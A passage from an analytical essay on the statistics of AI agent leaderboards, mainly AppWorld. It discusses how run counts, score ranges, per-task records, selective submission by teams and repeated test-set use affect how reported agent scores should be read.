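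These comparisons are also a poor guide to what current frontier models can do. The newest model in either paper's table is Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Terminal-Bench, a ranking of agents that work in the command line, had an entry with GPT-5.5 in May 2026 and entries with Claude 5 Fable in June. ReAct's 83.9% with Sonnet 4.5, an even older model, is the best indication of how a frontier model does on AppWorld's normal test under the usual procedure. CANOPY's average with a small open model is almost the same.

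### A ranking that counts runs

Princeton University hosts separate rankings for the two tests, *AppWorld Normal* and *AppWorld Challenge*. They include details that the official leaderboard's labels omit. Each row gives the number of runs and the cost, and a mark indicates that the Princeton team has reproduced the result. For agents with more than one run, the rankings also show the range from lowest to highest score.

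So far this has made little difference for AppWorld. Both rankings have 14 rows, each based on a single run with a model from 2024 or earlier. The best agent, which uses GPT-4o, scores 48.8% on the normal test and 30.2% on the challenge test.

One agent with GPT-4 Turbo cost $1,058 to run on the challenge test and solved 11.0% of the tasks, while one with GPT-4o cost $72 and solved 19.2%. The four agents that use the same version of GPT-4o score between 32.1% and 48.8% on the normal test, so the score depends on more than the model.

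A range from lowest to highest score is easy to understand, but it tends to widen as runs are added. With LOOP's rerun spread of 1.3 points, it would be about 2.2 points wide after three runs and 4.0 after ten (own calculation). The agent with the most runs would then look the least reliable, and an agent with one run would have no range. The ranking labels these ranges confidence intervals, but the probability that they contain the agent's long-run average depends on the number of runs. It is about 50% with two runs, 75% with three and 94% with five (own calculation). The range also covers only reruns on the same tasks.

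Terminal-Bench instead provides a run command that requests five attempts per task, and its leaderboard shows a ± figure next to each score. The top two entries in mid-2026 scored 83.4 ± 2.2 and 83.1 ± 2.0, a difference too small to rank one above the other.

### Records for every task

Stanford AIMS Lab has decrypted the bundles from AppWorld's official leaderboard and published which tasks each agent passed. Readers can use these results to make paired comparisons, which count only the tasks that one agent passed and the other failed. Average scores don't show which tasks those are.

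For example, CUGA solved 240 of the 417 challenge tasks and LOOP solved 197, a difference of 10.3 percentage points. Given those totals, the number of tasks that only one agent solved could be anywhere from 43 to 397. The standard error of the difference is 1.5 points in the first case and 4.7 in the second (own calculation, without adjusting for correlated variants). CUGA's lead is more than two standard errors in both cases, but a lead half as large would be convincing only in the first. The per-task records give the actual number and allow a scenario-by-scenario comparison, which accounts for the correlated variants.

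The records need checking before use. They list 521 items, although the two tests have 585 tasks. The overall scores for the models behind CANOPY, CUGA and LOOP (73.16%, 62.05% and 54.53%) still match their entries over all 585 tasks exactly, so perhaps the lab merged tasks with the same wording. The rows are also organized by model instead of agent. The row for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o averages four different agents (own calculation), so it can't be used to compare CANOPY with any single agent.

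Task-level records also can't correct for how a run was chosen. If a team submitted its luckiest run, the records show which tasks that run passed but don't cover the team's other runs.

### Selective submission and repeated testing

The best evidence on selective submission comes from a different kind of ranking, Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how some companies could privately test several versions of a model and publish only the best. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 versions raised the highest score by about 50 points. On a scale like that of chess ratings, a model rated 50 points above another would be expected to win 57% of the votes between them (own calculation). A weaker family of models could therefore overtake a stronger one that submitted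 only one version.

In that case the advantage came from privileged access to the ranking. AppWorld's tests run on the teams' own computers, so every team can test in private, and those with more computing power have the advantage. With LOOP's figures, the best of 20 evaluation runs of one checkpoint would be 2.4 points above average, and the best of 20 training runs would be 9.0 points above (own calculation). Almost any team has enough computing power for the 20 evaluations, but few could train 20 times for a single entry. A group that trains many variants anyway gets much of the same benefit unintentionally.

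Repeated testing can also inflate scores even when nobody hides a run. Pu and colleagues needed at least 36 passes over the normal test's 168 tasks to produce the results they report (own calculation). They fixed their checkpoint at step 90, so they didn't use those test scores to choose it. But after seeing 36 sets of test scores, researchers will find it hard to ignore them when they design the next method.

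Researchers usually choose checkpoints on the test set because they have no other data to choose on. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* trains models on maths as well as AppWorld, and tests the maths models on problems from AIME, an American competition. The researchers had no validation set for these problems, so they picked the checkpoint with the highest average score on the 2024 and 2025 tests, and they disclose this. On the 2024 problems, the top 8B model averaged 47% and the other five averaged 43% to 45%, so even a small inflation could change their order. On AppWorld, a team that trains on the whole dev split, as in *When Should Agents Think?*, faces the same problem unless it fixes its checkpoint in advance or sets aside other tasks.

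No one knows how much years of shared use have inflated AppWorld scores in general. Someone could measure this by writing another 168 tasks to the same specifications and running old and new agents on them. If all the agents' scores dropped by about the same amount, the new tasks would be harder, but if recent agents' scores dropped more, part of their apparent progress would be specific to the 168 tasks everyone has used since 2024.
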